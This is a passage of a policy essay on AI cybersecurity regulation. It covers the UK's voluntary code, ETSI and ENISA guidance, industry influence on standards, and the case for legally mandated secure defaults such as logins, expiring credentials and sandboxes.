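Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, with separate duties for developers, organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April and later into a full European standard.

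ETSI's document is a formal standard for AI security, published before any harmonised standard under the AI Act. Vendors can use it to reassure customers, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity under the Act, because the only harmonised standard by October 2026 was the one on quality management.

Voluntary codes can turn into law. Britain published a code for connected household devices in 2018, and ETSI based a standard on it. Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of such devices from giving them all the same default password. The process took about five and a half years, a long time in AI, but it shows that a legislature can outlaw a specific bad default without writing detailed rules for everything else.

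### Where official texts use the industry's material

Even public agencies start from documents that the industry helped write. ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) gives small manufacturers 22 principles, including restricting access when a product is first set up and turning off services it doesn't need. ENISA analysed guidance from NIST and OWASP, among others, and linked its principles to OWASP's 2025 list of web security risks. Six of the 33 people it thanks for comments listed OWASP as their affiliation, and others came from Red Hat and the Linux Foundation. Two more, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had helped lead CISA's secure-by-design campaign.

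This is weak evidence of capture. OWASP is a non-profit organisation, its web list isn't about AI, and ENISA also heard from the French and German cybersecurity agencies. The playbook is voluntary, so a vendor can't claim legal compliance just by following it. But manufacturers who use it to prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act may come to define "secure by default" by its principles, particularly while they lack harmonised standards.

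Companies also try to influence the rules directly. AWS, for example, has advised NIST on agent security. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed changes the Commission had made after the industry group commented on the draft. One change was meant to keep routine security fixes from triggering heavy compliance work. It helps both vendors and their customers, who would suffer if vendors delayed fixes to avoid paperwork.

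### Should the law set defaults?

Vendors often profit from weak defaults while customers bear the losses, which is one reason for binding rules. The Cyber Resilience Act gives a related reason, that users don't know enough to choose secure products. A law that binds every vendor would also stop those with strict defaults from losing developers to laxer rivals.

Fines can also change the sums for a vendor. In the earlier example, a weak default earned a vendor $20 a year per customer, or $200,000 from 10,000 customers. If the authorities would fine it $10 million, the weak default stops paying once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds

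200,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 2%.

The Act tells authorities to consider a company's size when setting fines, so a young company would probably get a smaller fine, and authorities would have to catch it more often to deter it. The fines' effect will depend largely on whether national authorities look for unsafe defaults or wait for a breach.

The case for waiting is that lawmakers may lock in the wrong practice. MCP's maintainers recommended automatic registration, then deprecated it within a year and a half. A law copying that recommendation would have required an outdated method, and amending a law takes much longer than revising a protocol. Rules can also burden small developers who publish useful software for free. Vendors sometimes improve security without a law, as Anyscale did when it made login the default in Ray.

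Ray's case is weak support for waiting, however, because that change came roughly three years after Bishop Fox reported the missing login. It is also hard to justify waiting for the technology to settle when requiring a login was already an established security practice.

The objection about outdated methods applies much more strongly to rules that prescribe a particular technology than to rules that prescribe a result. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly prescribes results. For example, it could require a gateway to keep out unauthorised users without specifying a login protocol. This leaves the requirements vague, because somebody still has to decide what "secure" means for each product. At first, vendors will largely decide this through their own risk assessments. Later, it will fall to the committees that write the harmonised standards, in which vendors' employees also take part.

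Binding rules are therefore easiest to justify for a few protections that nearly every deployer needs and authorities can check, such as a login, expiring credentials and a sandbox for code. It is too early to mandate guardrail thresholds. If the law required every filter to run at its highest sensitivity, the filters would block many honest customers, and Liu's tests show that a filter can do well on one benchmark and catch almost nothing on another.

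Hosted services are the hardest to justify excluding from the EU's secure-default rule. Their vendors know which settings customers use, can warn them before a change and can apply a new default to every new account on the same day. If the EU extended the rule to them, Microsoft might have to create new Foundry resources with long-lived keys turned off, though developers who needed keys could still turn them on.
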